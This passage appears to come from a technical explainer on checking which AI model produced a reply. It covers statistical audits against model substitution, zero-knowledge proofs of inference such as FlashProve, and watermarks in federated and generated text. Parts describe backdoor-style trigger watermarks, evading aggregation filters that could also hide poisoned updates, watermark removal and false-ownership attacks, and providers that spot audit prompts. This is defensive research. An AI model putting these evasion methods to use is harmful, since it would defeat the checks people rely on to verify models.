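A provider that recognises a test can send it to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Published benchmarks and fixed sets of questions are easy to recognise, and 250 requests to pick a number or a colour would probably stand out too. Ordinary prompts are harder to spot. Mei and colleagues drew theirs from real conversations, code and mathematics, and sent each one only once. Passing a test is evidence only about the period of the test, because the provider can change the model the next day.

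The other half of service integrity, as Zhou and colleagues define it, is correct billing. Text tests can't check this either, because customers pay for reasoning they never see.

Stronger evidence requires the provider's cooperation, through either cryptographic proofs or hardware attestation of the running software. Hardware attestation can have little effect on speed. When Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model in a graphics processor's protected mode, with 64 simultaneous requests, it handled 2.88% fewer tokens per second than without it.

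### What pooling would add

A single research team ran each of these audits, but their figures suggest how much customers could gain by working together. In the hard case from Mei and colleagues, an older release answers 10% of requests with short replies. One customer with 100 requests has a 19% chance of detecting this, while four customers who combine their requests have a 62% chance.

If the four test separately instead, there is a 57% chance that at least one of them raises an alarm, nearly as high as with pooling. But if each test has a 5% false alarm rate, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of the four wrongly accuses an honest provider, compared with 5% for the pooled test. Pooling doesn't help when a test doesn't respond to a particular substitute, as with the older model on its developer's platform.

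The group would also need separate results for each customer. A provider might cheat only its smallest customers, and combining their requests with everyone else's would make the cheating harder to detect.

Customers may be unwilling to share their prompts, which can contain private data, and the *API-TAIL* method wouldn't require them to. Each customer could score the replies privately and share only two numbers for each possible temperature: the sum of the scores and the number of scores above 3. Adding up all the customers' numbers would give the same result as one large test. The group would still have to trust its members, since a competitor could submit false numbers to discredit a provider.

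Sharing reference data may be the easiest first step. Customers who can't reach the official service can't collect official answers to compare, but an auditor in another country could collect them once and share them with everyone. Some public testing platforms already offer automated checks of resold models, and several resellers now display "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages. A badge would be more credible if several independent testers had checked the service through ordinary customer accounts, using prompts that the reseller couldn't predict.

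## FlashProve and cryptographic proof of which model answered

A statistical audit can show that a batch of replies probably came from the wrong model, but it can't establish which model wrote any one of them. A cooperating provider can offer stronger evidence by supplying a mathematical proof with each reply. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a free research prototype that does this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists authors from organizations including Anthropic, EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, which develops cryptographic proofs for blockchains.

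FlashProve produces zkSNARKs, which are short proofs that are quick to check and reveal no secret data. The provider sends each proof as a single message, so the customer can check it later without contacting the provider again.

### From commitment to verified reply

If the provider behind the pharmacist's assistant used FlashProve, it would compute a commitment to the model's weights and publish it before taking requests. A commitment is a short value, much like the hash in a signed model file. Nobody can feasibly find other weights that fit it, so the provider can't change models without publishing a new commitment. Unlike an ordinary file hash, this commitment also lets the provider efficiently prove statements about the weights without revealing them.

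The provider then answers the request. Afterwards a program called the prover takes the prompt, the reply and the weights, and builds the proof. Let $K$ be the published commitment, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the reply, and $f_W(x)$ the reply that a model with weights $W$ gives. The proof is evidence for this statement:

$$\text{the provider knows weights } W \text{ with } \mathrm{Com}(W)=K \text{ and } f_W(x)=y,$$

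where $\mathrm{Com}$ is the procedure that turns weights into a commitment. The customer gives $K$, $x$, $y$ and the proof to a second program, the verifier, which accepts or rejects them without ever receiving $W$. If someone changed a word of the reply on its way to the customer, $y$ would no longer equal $f_W(x)$ and the check would fail.

The customer also has to know whose commitment $K$ is. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the customer needs to get it from a trusted party other than the service under test. Otherwise a reseller could commit to Qwen2.5-7B, label the commitment "GPT-4o-mini" and supply a valid proof with every reply. The developer could prevent this by signing the commitment, as publishers sign model files. A reseller without the closed model's weights would then have to pass on the developer's proofs, and would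 have no proof for a reply from a substitute model.

### What the cryptography promises

Cryptographers want a proof of this kind to have three properties. Completeness means the verifier accepts every honestly made proof of a true statement. Soundness means a cheating provider with realistic computing power has a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Zero knowledge means the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the statement.

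Some of these properties are easy to get without the others. A verifier could be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything, but neither would be useful. A provider could get both completeness and soundness by publishing the weights and letting customers rerun the model, but few developers of closed models would agree to that.

Zero knowledge applies only to the proof. The replies still carry information about the weights, so an attack that recovers part of a model by sending queries would still work. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), citing Anthropic's technical report, says that FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and that the time it takes to build a proof could leak information about the weights. Anthropic did not fix the timing leak in this version.

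### Checking a matrix product

It may seem odd that anyone can check a huge calculation without repeating it. Most of the work in running a language model consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, and there is a well-known shortcut for checking such a product. Suppose a provider claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

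With the matrices named $A$, $B$ and $C$, the claim is $AB=C$. The checker picks two random numbers, say 2 and 5, and writes them as a column $r$. Multiplying $B$ by $r$ gives $(40, 54)$, and multiplying $A$ by that gives $(148, 336)$. Multiplying $C$ by $r$ also gives $(148, 336)$, so the claim passes. If the provider had claimed 51 instead of 50 in the last position of $C$, multiplying $C$ by $r$ would have given $(148, 341)$ and the check would have failed.

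The provider must not know $r$ in advance. If it knew the numbers would be 2 and 5, it could replace the bottom row of $C$ with $(48, 48)$, which is wrong but still gives 336. When the checker picks each number at random from a million possibilities after seeing $C$, a wrong answer has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing.

For matrices this small, the check saves no work, because it takes 12 multiplications and the ordinary method takes only eight. It does save work on larger matrices. With 5,000 rows and columns, the check takes 75 million multiplications and the ordinary method takes 125 billion.

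FlashProve also requires the prover to fix its claims before it learns the random challenge. Unlike the checker in the example, which sees all three matrices, FlashProve's verifier never sees the weights, so the prover must also show that the hidden numbers are the ones in the commitment. The proof also has to cover a long chain of operations, many of which aren't matrix products.

*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes the method as an interactive oracle proof converted into a cryptographic proof using hash functions. In an interactive oracle proof, the verifier sends random challenges and reads only a few positions of the prover's long answers. The usual way to remove this back-and-forth is to compute each challenge by hashing everything the prover has fixed so far. The prover can't choose the challenge, because changing any earlier claim changes the hash. Anthropic says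 relying on hash functions should also protect the proofs against quantum computers.

### The test on Llama 4 Maverick

The FlashProve team tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 17 billion of those parameters for each token. The team used a version that a third party had compressed to 4 bits per weight, and ran it in integer arithmetic. The commitment therefore identifies that compressed version, not Meta's original. This could be valuable to customers, since compression is often hard to detect with statistical audits.

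| Measure | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens per second | One H100 GPU and 24 processor cores, 24 requests at a time |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB | One request of 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds, or 21 on a single thread | Ordinary processor with 24 threads, no GPU |
| Time to commit to the weights | About 39 minutes | Once for about 16 million requests |
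| Overhead | About 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load | GPU time that vLLM needs to process the same text |

Anthropic measured these figures itself, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and Razzaq. The comparison used vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, to run Maverick in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic on eight H100s, and the overhead is per GPU. According to Ticong, the baseline was prompt processing, in which a model reads existing text. Generating a token usually takes more GPU time than reading one, so the overhead would probably be lower for a service that writes long replies, though it would still be far too high for routine use.

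Proving one request at a time is much slower, at 17.41 tokens per second, so a full request takes about a minute. In a batch of 24, each request takes about nine seconds of GPU time, but the whole batch takes nearly four minutes. Committing to the weights takes little compute by comparison, because one commitment covers 16 million requests, which a single GPU would need more than four years to prove at the batch speed. Storage is a bigger concern, because a million such requests a day would produce about 19 terabytes of proofs.

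The limit of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words, covers the prompt and the reply together. A system prompt, a few pages from a drug database and the pharmacist's question would probably exceed it before the model wrote anything. The main benchmark also checked only one generated token per request. The team reports no measurable change in speed when it checked every token of the reply, but a customer must check that the proof covers the whole reply, because one valid token is little evidence that the others are valid.

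Even so, the speed is a large advance. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting on verification, reports that such proofs have been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Maverick, according to the Anthropic report that Infobae describes. FlashProve's batch speed is more than 5,000 times VerInf's. The closest competitor may be Attestable, a company that reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable allows 16,000 tokens per request and labels its results as alpha. Attestable hasn't published its code, so outsiders can't easily test the reported speed.

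A provider could reduce the GPU time by proving only some replies. FlashProve works on finished replies, so a customer could receive a reply and then decide at random whether to demand a proof. Proving 1% of requests would add 72% to 94% to the GPU time in Anthropic's comparison, instead of multiplying it many times. If a provider used a substitute model for 10% of replies, 30 random demands would have a 96% chance of including at least one of those replies. The customer would have to treat a refusal to provide a proof as a failed proof, and the provider would have to serve the integer version of the model from the start.

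### Why ordinary replies fail the check

Services normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds intermediate results, whereas FlashProve proves an exact integer calculation. When two next tokens are almost tied, the two methods can rank them differently.

Under the strict rule, every token the proof checks must be the integer model's highest-scoring choice. The team scored 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point software against the integer model, without building full proofs. None matched at every position.

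The check can fail this completely even when the two versions differ only slightly. If they agreed on 99% of tokens and the disagreements were independent, a 500-token reply would have less than a 1% chance of matching throughout. Replies from services that draw tokens at random would match even less often. An honest provider would therefore fail the check on almost every ordinary reply, so such a failure is no evidence of substitution.

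FlashProve also has a looser rule, which accepts tokens that aren't the model's first choice as long as they stay within set limits. This allows for harmless differences, but it also lets other text pass. If the limits allowed either of two tokens at each of 20 positions, more than a million different replies would pass, and an attacker could pick whichever suited them. A closely related model might also write replies that stay within the limits. Ticong explains that passing the looser check doesn't establish how the text was generated.

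The looser rule may still be useful in a statistical audit. Customers of a closed model can't calculate the scores that *API-TAIL* relies on, but in principle the provider could calculate them and prove them correct without revealing the weights. This check would be weaker than an exact match but easier to combine with normal service.

### What is proved and what runs

The team wrote its mathematical arguments in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The checked proofs show that the protocol, as written in Lean, is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem.

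Customers would normally use a faster verifier written in C++, which has no such guarantee. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but that doesn't rule out a bug that only a specially crafted false proof would trigger. In a serious dispute, it would make sense to run the slower verifier.

FlashProve exists in three forms, the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code, and the team doesn't promise that they match. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person has to read those definitions to see whether they describe the right thing. Help Net Security reports that the repository includes an interactive visualiser to help with this. Human review matters more because Anthropic's Claude helped optimise the system.

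No part of the prover has been formally verified. This is a bigger problem for the provider than for customers. A bug in the prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak information about the weights through the proofs, which zero knowledge is supposed to prevent.

According to Ticong, the repository describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact. Mint reports that Anthropic hasn't announced plans to use FlashProve in its own products.

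### zkLLM, TOPLOC and other cheaper checks

zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang introduced in 2024, is an earlier system of zero-knowledge proofs for language models. It gives the same kind of guarantee as FlashProve and also requires the provider to commit to the weights and build proofs. For a model with 13 billion parameters, its authors report that a proof takes less than 15 minutes and fills less than 200 kilobytes, about a hundredth of the size of FlashProve's. The small size has a price. zkLLM's commitments rely on elliptic curves, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break.

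TOPLOC, released by the company Prime Intellect in 2025, instead has the provider record a compact fingerprint of the largest values in the model's internal calculations as it generates text. A checker with the same weights later runs the model over the finished text and compares the values, allowing for small rounding differences. The checker processes the whole text at once, which is much faster than generating it token by token. In its developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

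| | FlashProve | zkLLM | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Cryptographic, for the integer model | Cryptographic, for the integer model | Based on experiments |
| Reported cost | About a minute for a single 1,024-token request | Under 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model | 258 bytes stored per 32 tokens, plus a rerun by the checker |
| What the checker needs | Commitment and proof | Commitment and proof | The weights and usually a GPU |
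| What the provider must do | Commit and build proofs | Commit and build proofs | Record and send fingerprints |

TOPLOC suits open-weight models, and closed models if the developer trusts an auditor with access. It works with ordinary floating-point software, so it avoids the problem that made the 192 replies fail. But a provider could have a cheaper model write the reply, then run the promised model over the finished text to get a genuine fingerprint. FlashProve's strict rule requires every token to match the promised model's output, so it would prevent this, but the looser rule might not.

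Another approach is to check only parts of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to a record of all the steps and then reveals a few that the checker picks at random. In tests on a small image model and on Llama-2-7B, this cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The check is less certain, however, because a small sample can miss a change that affects only a few steps.

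Hardware attestation takes far less computation than FlashProve, but it requires customers to trust the provider's hardware, which FlashProve doesn't. Attestation is probably the more realistic choice for most commercial services at present.

### A valid proof of a wrong answer

A valid proof shows that a particular set of weights produces a particular reply to a particular prompt. If the committed model wrongly tells a pharmacist that two drugs are safe together, the proof is still valid. A harmful reply from a model with a triggered backdoor also passes, because the model's weights did produce it.

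The verifier also needs the full prompt, but the pharmacist sees only the question. The software company would have to reveal its system prompt and the pages it retrieved, or check the proofs itself. Its check could reveal whether the provider had secretly added instructions. It wouldn't expose a bad change to the system prompt by one of the company's own employees, because the proof would be valid for the altered prompt. For the same reason, FlashProve alone would not have flagged the change to Grok's instructions.

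Proofs could still make safety testing more useful. An outside evaluator can't normally tell whether the model it tested is the one customers later receive. If the evaluator and the customers checked the replies they received against the same commitment, customers would know that the evaluator had tested the same weights. They would still need to know which prompts the evaluator used, because a model that refuses a dangerous request under one system prompt may answer it under another.

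## Watermarks in jointly trained models

A FlashProve proof ties a reply to a particular set of weights, but it doesn't show who owns those weights or how the provider got them. Ownership is especially hard to settle when several organisations trained the model together. Suppose five hospitals want a shared model that answers pharmacists' questions, but none may hand over its patient records. They can use federated learning, in which a server sends out the current model each round and averages the updates the hospitals return. Every hospital ends up with a complete working copy that it could sell.

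If all copies of a model are identical, a leaked copy gives no clue to its source. A watermark can provide that clue, and engineers mainly hide watermarks in a model's weights or its behaviour. A watermark in the weights is a pattern that someone with a secret key can calculate from the model file. A watermark in the behaviour is an unusual answer to a secret query, which the owner can check for through an ordinary API. Watermarks in the weights can hold more information, but checking them requires the model file, which a thief who sells access to a stolen model is unlikely to hand over.

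### From FedTracker to EmbTracker

Shao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *FedTracker*, combined the two. The server gives the shared model one behavioural mark, so that the group can show through an API that a suspect model is theirs. It also writes a different string of bits, a fingerprint, into the weights of each participant's copy. If $W$ is the chosen set of weights, $A_i$ a secret matrix of random numbers for participant $i$, and $F_i$ that participant's fingerprint, the server adjusts the weights towards

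$$\mathrm{sgn}(A_iW)=F_i,$$

where $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each number. To trace a leak, the server applies every participant's matrix to the leaked weights and suspects the participant whose fingerprint fits best. Somebody always fits best, even if the model came from elsewhere, so the group first has to establish that the model is its own.

Adding a watermark can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. The server in FedTracker has no training data, so it uses artificial examples to teach the model the behavioural mark. When Shao and colleagues tried an earlier method that did this without precautions, the accuracy of a small image classifier with ten participants fell from 86.79% to 27.91%. FedTracker keeps a running total of the changes from ordinary training and removes any part of the watermark training that goes in the opposite direction.

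FedTracker needs the weights to name the leaker. *EmbTracker*, from March 2026, puts each participant's mark in the model's behaviour instead. It does this through the embeddings that represent tokens:

1. Each participant signs a message with a private key. The server hashes the signature and uses the result to pick a word from the model's vocabulary as that participant's trigger.
2. The server trains a single embedding so that any sentence containing it produces a set response.
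3. Before sending out a copy, the server gives this embedding to the recipient's trigger word.
4. If a suspect service appears, the server sends it test questions containing each participant's trigger in turn.

The server trains the embedding only once, so extra participants add very little work. In Llama-2-7B, an embedding has 4,096 numbers, less than a millionth of the model. The participants' training doesn't change the embedding because they adjust small added modules, not the embeddings.

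Let $V_k$ be the share of test questions with participant $k$'s trigger that produce the set response. The server names participant $k$ only if

$$V_k\ge 0.9 \quad\text{and}\quad V_i<0.9 \text{ for every other participant } i.$$

Two participants could get the same trigger by chance. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words, the probability of this is about 0.14% in a group of ten, but about 14% in a group of 100. A large group should therefore check for duplicates before training starts.

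The main tests had ten participants and used BERT, Llama-2-7B and a Qwen model that also accepts images. Across 22 combinations of task and data split, the verification rate ($V_k$ for the true recipient) ranged from 95.2% to 100%. Accuracy on the model's intended task usually changed by less than two percentage points, although it fell by 3.4 points on one set of questions about images. On two question-answering tasks, the other participants' triggers produced the preset response less than 10% of the time.

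*EmbTracker* also reports that FedTracker scored 86% to 89% in 11 of 12 classification tests, below the 90% threshold. The comparison seems unfair to the older method because FedTracker was set to stop strengthening a fingerprint once its similarity score passed 0.85. FedTracker also selects the best match, so it doesn't need to reach 90%.

### Removing or misusing a participant's mark

A leaker will probably try to remove the mark before selling the model. After further training on other data, the verification rate was above or close to 90% in almost every test. A rate just below 90% may be a problem, since the leaker would be cleared under the 90% rule. The mark also survived the deletion of up to 30% of the model's parameters, and deleting more made the model less accurate than it was before the joint training. The rate stayed above 95% when the weights were stored at other levels of precision.

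In another test, the leaker added a second mark of the same kind. The original trigger still worked 98.43% of the time and the new one 99.67%, so both parties could claim the model. *EmbTracker* proposes that participants register their triggers and the date with a trusted authority, and that the earliest claim wins. This would defeat an outsider who adds a mark after the theft.

None of these attackers knew which word carried the mark, but a participant might find out. If the group started from a public model and didn't change its embeddings during training, a participant could find the marked embedding by comparing their copy with the public weights. Two participants could also find their marks by comparing their copies, and each could then restore the original embedding from the other's file. The removal tests don't include either comparison. *EmbTracker* assumes that participants don't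 know about the marks and don't work together, so the method is probably best at catching a careless leaker.

The mark is also a backdoor, much like the one that ProjectDiscovery planted in a Qwen model. In the text-generation tests, the set response was an invitation to click on a malicious link, represented by a placeholder. A real group would choose a harmless response, but each hospital would still be running a model with a hidden trigger it hadn't been told about.

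The server is a bigger concern because it makes every marked copy. A dishonest server could leak the third hospital's copy and let that hospital take the blame. The trace would identify the right copy, but the hospital could not prove its innocence from the mark alone.

### A key that takes three hospitals to use

*Collaborative Threshold Watermarking* (Bakr, Ambreth and Lukas, 2026) addresses the related problem that anyone who holds a watermark key can use it to remove the mark. Its method divides the key so that nobody has all of it. For example, five hospitals could share a key so that any three can check a suspect model together, but two can't.

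The real key is a list of random numbers, one for each weight in the model. Suppose a model has two weights and its key is $(7, -4)$. To split the 7 among the hospitals, a trusted dealer picks a random quadratic that equals 7 at $x=0$, such as $7+2x+x^2$, and gives hospital 1 the value at $x=1$, hospital 2 the value at $x=2$, and so on. The dealer does the same for $-4$ with $-4+x+x^2$, then deletes the key.

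| Hospital | Share of 7 | Share of −4 | Result for suspect weights (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 18 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 32 |
| 3 | 22 | 8 | 52 |
| 4 | 31 | 16 | 78 |
| 5 | 42 | 26 | 110 |

Three points determine a quadratic, so hospitals 1, 2 and 3 could recover the first number as $3\times10-3\times15+22=7$. Two points aren't enough, because for every possible secret there is a quadratic that passes through both. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing at all.)

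The hospitals don't have to recover the key to check a model. Each one multiplies the suspect weights by its own shares and adds the results, which gives the last column of the table. Hospitals 1, 2 and 3 then calculate

$$3\times18-3\times32+52=10.$$

The full key would give the same answer, $2\times7+1\times(-4)=10$. Hospitals 3, 4 and 5 also get 10, using the multipliers 10, −15 and 6. The group learns how closely the model matches the key, and the key stays secret for the next check. If the hospital that leaked the model refuses to help, the other four can still run the check.

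To decide whether the match is close enough, the group converts it into a score:

$$z=\frac{\cos(\theta,\tau)-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the suspect model's list of weights, $\tau$ is the key, and the cosine measures how closely the two lists align in direction. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from comparing unmarked models with random keys. Bakr and colleagues count a score of 4 or more as a match. In one of their tests, a cosine of about 0.04 reached that score, so a very faint mark is enough for a match in a model with millions of weights.

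If scores from unmarked models follow a normal distribution, about 3.2 in 100,000 would reach 4. The researchers checked the distribution's shape with 10,000 comparisons drawn from five models. That is too few to measure such a rare event directly, so the estimated false positive rate assumes that the scores remain normally distributed far into the tail.

The shared mark remained detectable with 128 participants. When each participant added a separate mark instead, averaging diluted the marks below the threshold with 16 or more participants. At the recommended strength, the shared mark lowered accuracy by at most about 0.3 percentage points.

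Bakr and colleagues tested removal attacks on models with 32 participants. The attackers retrained the model on up to 20% of the training data, and some also used earlier versions of the model to estimate the key. They could push the score below 4 only by badly damaging the model's accuracy. Deleting 90% of the weights or compressing the weights to 4 bits didn't remove the mark either. Distillation, in which an attacker trains a new model to imitate the old one, did remove it because it transfers the behaviour but not the pattern in the weights. However, the new model was useful only when the attacker had about a fifth of the training data.

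That is less reassuring for a small group than for a large one. With 32 equal participants, an attacker would need the data of six or seven to reach 20%, the largest share tested. With five equal hospitals, each already has 20%, and two working together would have 40%.

The tests also used only small image classifiers, with similar data for every participant. The method might work on a language model, but the experiments don't show that it does. Checking the mark requires the suspect model's weights, and a successful check establishes that the model came from the group but doesn't identify which member leaked it.

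### Traces of marked training text

A hospital may also want evidence that someone trained a model on its data. If the data are text written by a language model, the hospital can watermark the text by having that model slightly favour certain tokens, chosen with a secret key. A model trained on the text picks up some of the same preference. The hospital can test for this by running the suspect model over the watermarked text and counting how often its next-token predictions are favoured tokens.

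The result is a p-value, the chance of seeing a match at least this strong in a model that never trained on the text. Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025), in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, measured it in a simulation with 30 participants. Two of them, holding 6.6% of the data, trained on marked text. With the small language model Pythia-410M and the question-and-answer dataset Alpaca, the p-value fell from 0.302 before training to $4.96\times10^{-24}$ afterwards.

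A p-value that small is overwhelming evidence, but it shouldn't be read as literal odds, because a slight error in the statistical assumptions would matter far more than chance. It was also the best result in the study. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, gave a p-value of 0.169 on ordinary web text, too high to count as evidence of the watermark. A different watermark, designed to leave the overall word probabilities unchanged, left no detectable trace in any of the models.

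All this assumes that the server simply averages the participants' updates. Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with a server that first discards the updates that differ most from the rest.

| Training text | Model | p-value with averaging | p-value with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Pythia-160M | $1.27\times10^{-3}$ | 0.550 |
| Web text | Pythia-410M | $2.41\times10^{-8}$ | 0.613 |
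| Alpaca | Pythia-160M | $1.59\times10^{-11}$ | 0.231 |
| Alpaca | Pythia-410M | $4.96\times10^{-24}$ | 0.282 |

The filter removed the trace every time, even when 30% of the participants used marked text. The updates from these participants stood out partly because their text came from a model while the other participants used text written by people. The watermark itself also made the updates stand out, since the trace still disappeared when everyone trained on model-written text. In the test with Pythia-160M and web text, about half of the updates the filter discarded came from participants who hadn't marked anything.

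Servers normally use such a filter to keep a malicious participant from poisoning the shared model. An honest operator taking this sensible precaution could therefore erase the hospital's evidence without knowing it existed.

### When participants don't trust the server

*Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, October 2026) found that older watermarks survived two weaker filters but not the strongest one tested. It then introduced CAMOMARK, a watermark for participants who suspect that the server is trying to remove their marks. CAMOMARK keeps each marked update close to an ordinary one so that more marked updates get past the filter, and relies on a faint signal building up over 150 or 300 rounds of training.

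The experiments covered three models of up to a billion parameters and two sets of training text. Each marking participant held 3.3% of the data and searched for its own mark alone. Across the six combinations of model and text, the typical p-value ranged from 0.0036 to 0.046. All six are below the usual limit of 0.05, but a test with that limit would wrongly flag about one unrelated model in 20, so a hospital with such a result would have good reason to ask questions but only weak evidence for an accusation.

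Participants can get much stronger evidence by pooling their keys, as customers can by pooling their audits of an API. For a Qwen model trained on Alpaca, the p-value was 0.018 for one participant, $4.9\times10^{-7}$ for two together and $5.1\times10^{-11}$ for four. With Pythia, however, pooling three participants' keys gave a p-value of 0.104, which would count as a failure.

Pooling keys also made the watermark harder to remove after training. Huang and colleagues attacked it with further training, weight deletion and distillation. Of 54 attacks, 21 pushed the p-value above 0.05 when participants searched alone, but none did when two participants combined their keys.

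CAMOMARK gets past a filter meant mainly to stop poisoned updates, and a malicious participant could presumably hide a poisoned update in a similar way. A group that accepts this kind of watermark therefore needs another defence against poisoning.

It may be better to check the server directly. VerifiableFL, a research system for federated learning, uses hardware attestation to record the training steps. Protected parts of the participants' and the server's machines sign statements of which operations they ran on which inputs, and an auditor checks that the statements are consistent. The auditor could see whether the server averaged the updates as promised or ran a filter nobody had agreed to, and whether each participant cleaned its data as agreed. The records can't show that the original data were accurate. They also depend on the hardware's signing keys staying secret, as the locks on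 model weights do.

### False claims of ownership

A thief can also dispute a watermark without removing it, by claiming to have found a different one. Researchers call this an ambiguity attack. In some schemes, such as FedTracker, the owner reads the watermark by multiplying the weights by a secret matrix and keeping the signs. Someone who has the weights can invent a string of bits and work backwards to a matrix that produces it. This matrix appears to work as a secret key, so an outsider may be unable to tell which claim is real.

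Yang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *FedSOV*, take away the thief's freedom to choose. The matrix is public and fixed in advance, for example by a standards body. The bits aren't free either, because they come from the participants' public keys:

$$h=H(pk_1\,\|\,pk_2\,\|\cdots\|\,pk_K).$$

Here $pk_i$ is the public key of participant $i$, the bars mean that the server joins the keys end to end, and $H$ is a hash function. The participants train the resulting bits, $h$, into the weights. The hash has the same length for any number of participants, so a large group doesn't need a longer watermark.

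To prove ownership, a participant shows the list of public keys. The verifier hashes the list, reads the bits from the model and compares the two. The participant then signs a message with the private key for one of the public keys. A thief can copy the list but can't produce the signature, and a list of the thief's own keys would have the wrong hash. The verifier should choose a new message each time, as a website does with a hardware key, so that the thief can't reuse an old signature.

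A hash normally has to match exactly, but further training or an attempt at removal can flip some of the watermark's bits in the model. Yang and colleagues calculate that with a 2,048-bit mark the proof remains secure if at least 82.1% of the bits are right, which allows about 366 errors. A thief would therefore need at least 1,682 matching bits, whereas an unrelated string would match about half, or 1,024, and would rarely be more than 70 away from that.

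The signature has another advantage over the secret test inputs in *Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning*, which the owner has to reveal to a trusted arbitrator. A FedSOV participant never reveals the private key, so a curious verifier learns nothing that would help anyone make a false claim later.

FedSOV requires access to the weights and assumes that the participants are honest. Any of them can make a valid claim, including one who sold the model. A thief could also train a second mark into the stolen copy, using new keys and the same public matrix. If both marks survive, each side can produce a valid signature, and the participants would need a dated record showing that their mark came first.

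## SynthID-Text and how text watermarks work

The hidden marks in the five hospitals' model can help identify a stolen copy, but they can't show whether a language model wrote a suspicious email. That requires a mark in the text itself. Unlike the invisible characters in Zhang, Lyu and Li's three-layer design, a statistical watermark is in the choice of words, so removing it means changing them.

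### How a secret key tilts a choice

The serving software converts the model's scores, called logits, into probabilities and uses them to draw each token at random. After "This combination can cause", for instance, "serious" might have a probability of 40% and "severe" 30%. Either word suits the sentence, so a secret key can influence the draw without making the text worse for readers.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a watermark that splits the vocabulary in two. The software hashes the preceding token or tokens with a key and uses the result to pick a random "green" list. All other tokens are red. It then adds a fixed amount, $\delta$, to the logit of every green token before sampling the next token. The list changes with the context, so no word is always green. If $\delta$ is 2, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of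 about 7.4. If one green and one red token were the only candidates and equally likely, their chances would become 88% and 12%.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the test as

$$z=\frac{|s|-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $|s|$ is the number that are green, and $\gamma$ is the green list's share of the vocabulary. The top line is the surplus of green tokens over what chance would produce, and the bottom line is the standard deviation. With a 25% green list, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones. If it contains 80, then

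$$z=\frac{80-50}{\sqrt{0.25\times0.75\times200}}\approx\frac{30}{6.12}\approx4.9.$$

On a normal curve, chance alone would produce a score that high about once in 2 million texts. According to *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), however, the z-score produces more false positives than expected. An exact calculation for this example gives about one in 450,000, more than four times as many. Both figures assume that each token in an unmarked text has an independent 25% chance of being green. A text that repeats a phrase breaks this assumption, because the same words in the same context get the same colour every time.

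A small green list and a large $\delta$ make the mark strong even in short texts, but they reduce the quality of the writing somewhat. The random split can also put the best word on the red list. In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' tests, with $\delta$ set to 2 and software that compared several continuations before choosing one, the average score passed 5 after 35 tokens.

### The tournament in SynthID-Text

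Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, introduced SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's text watermark. The software draws several candidates from the model's own probabilities, then uses the key to choose among them in a knockout tournament. With four candidates it works like this:

1. The software hashes the last four tokens together with the key. The result gives every token in the vocabulary two scores, one for each round, and each score is 0 or 1.
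2. It draws four candidates, say "serious", "severe", "significant" and "dangerous". A likely word can appear more than once.
3. It pairs them at random. "Serious" scores 0 in the first round and "severe" scores 1, so "severe" goes through. "Significant" and "dangerous" both score 1, and a random tie-break sends "significant" through.
4. In the second round "severe" scores 1 and "significant" scores 0, so "severe" becomes the next token.

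To check a text, a detector with the key recalculates the scores and averages them:

$$\mathrm{Score}(x)=\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}g_\ell(x_t,r_t).$$

Here $m$ is the number of rounds, $r_t$ is the hash at position $t$, and $g_\ell(x_t,r_t)$ is the score of token $x_t$ in round $\ell$. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text somewhat more. As with the green list, the detector doesn't need the model.

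Each extra round adds evidence, but less each time, because earlier rounds have used up some of the available randomness. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Literally running a 30-round tournament would require about a billion candidates for every token, so the software can instead calculate the effect on all the probabilities at once. In the team's own tests, the method detected marked text better than the strongest earlier schemes and added almost no delay.

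### In what sense the text is unchanged

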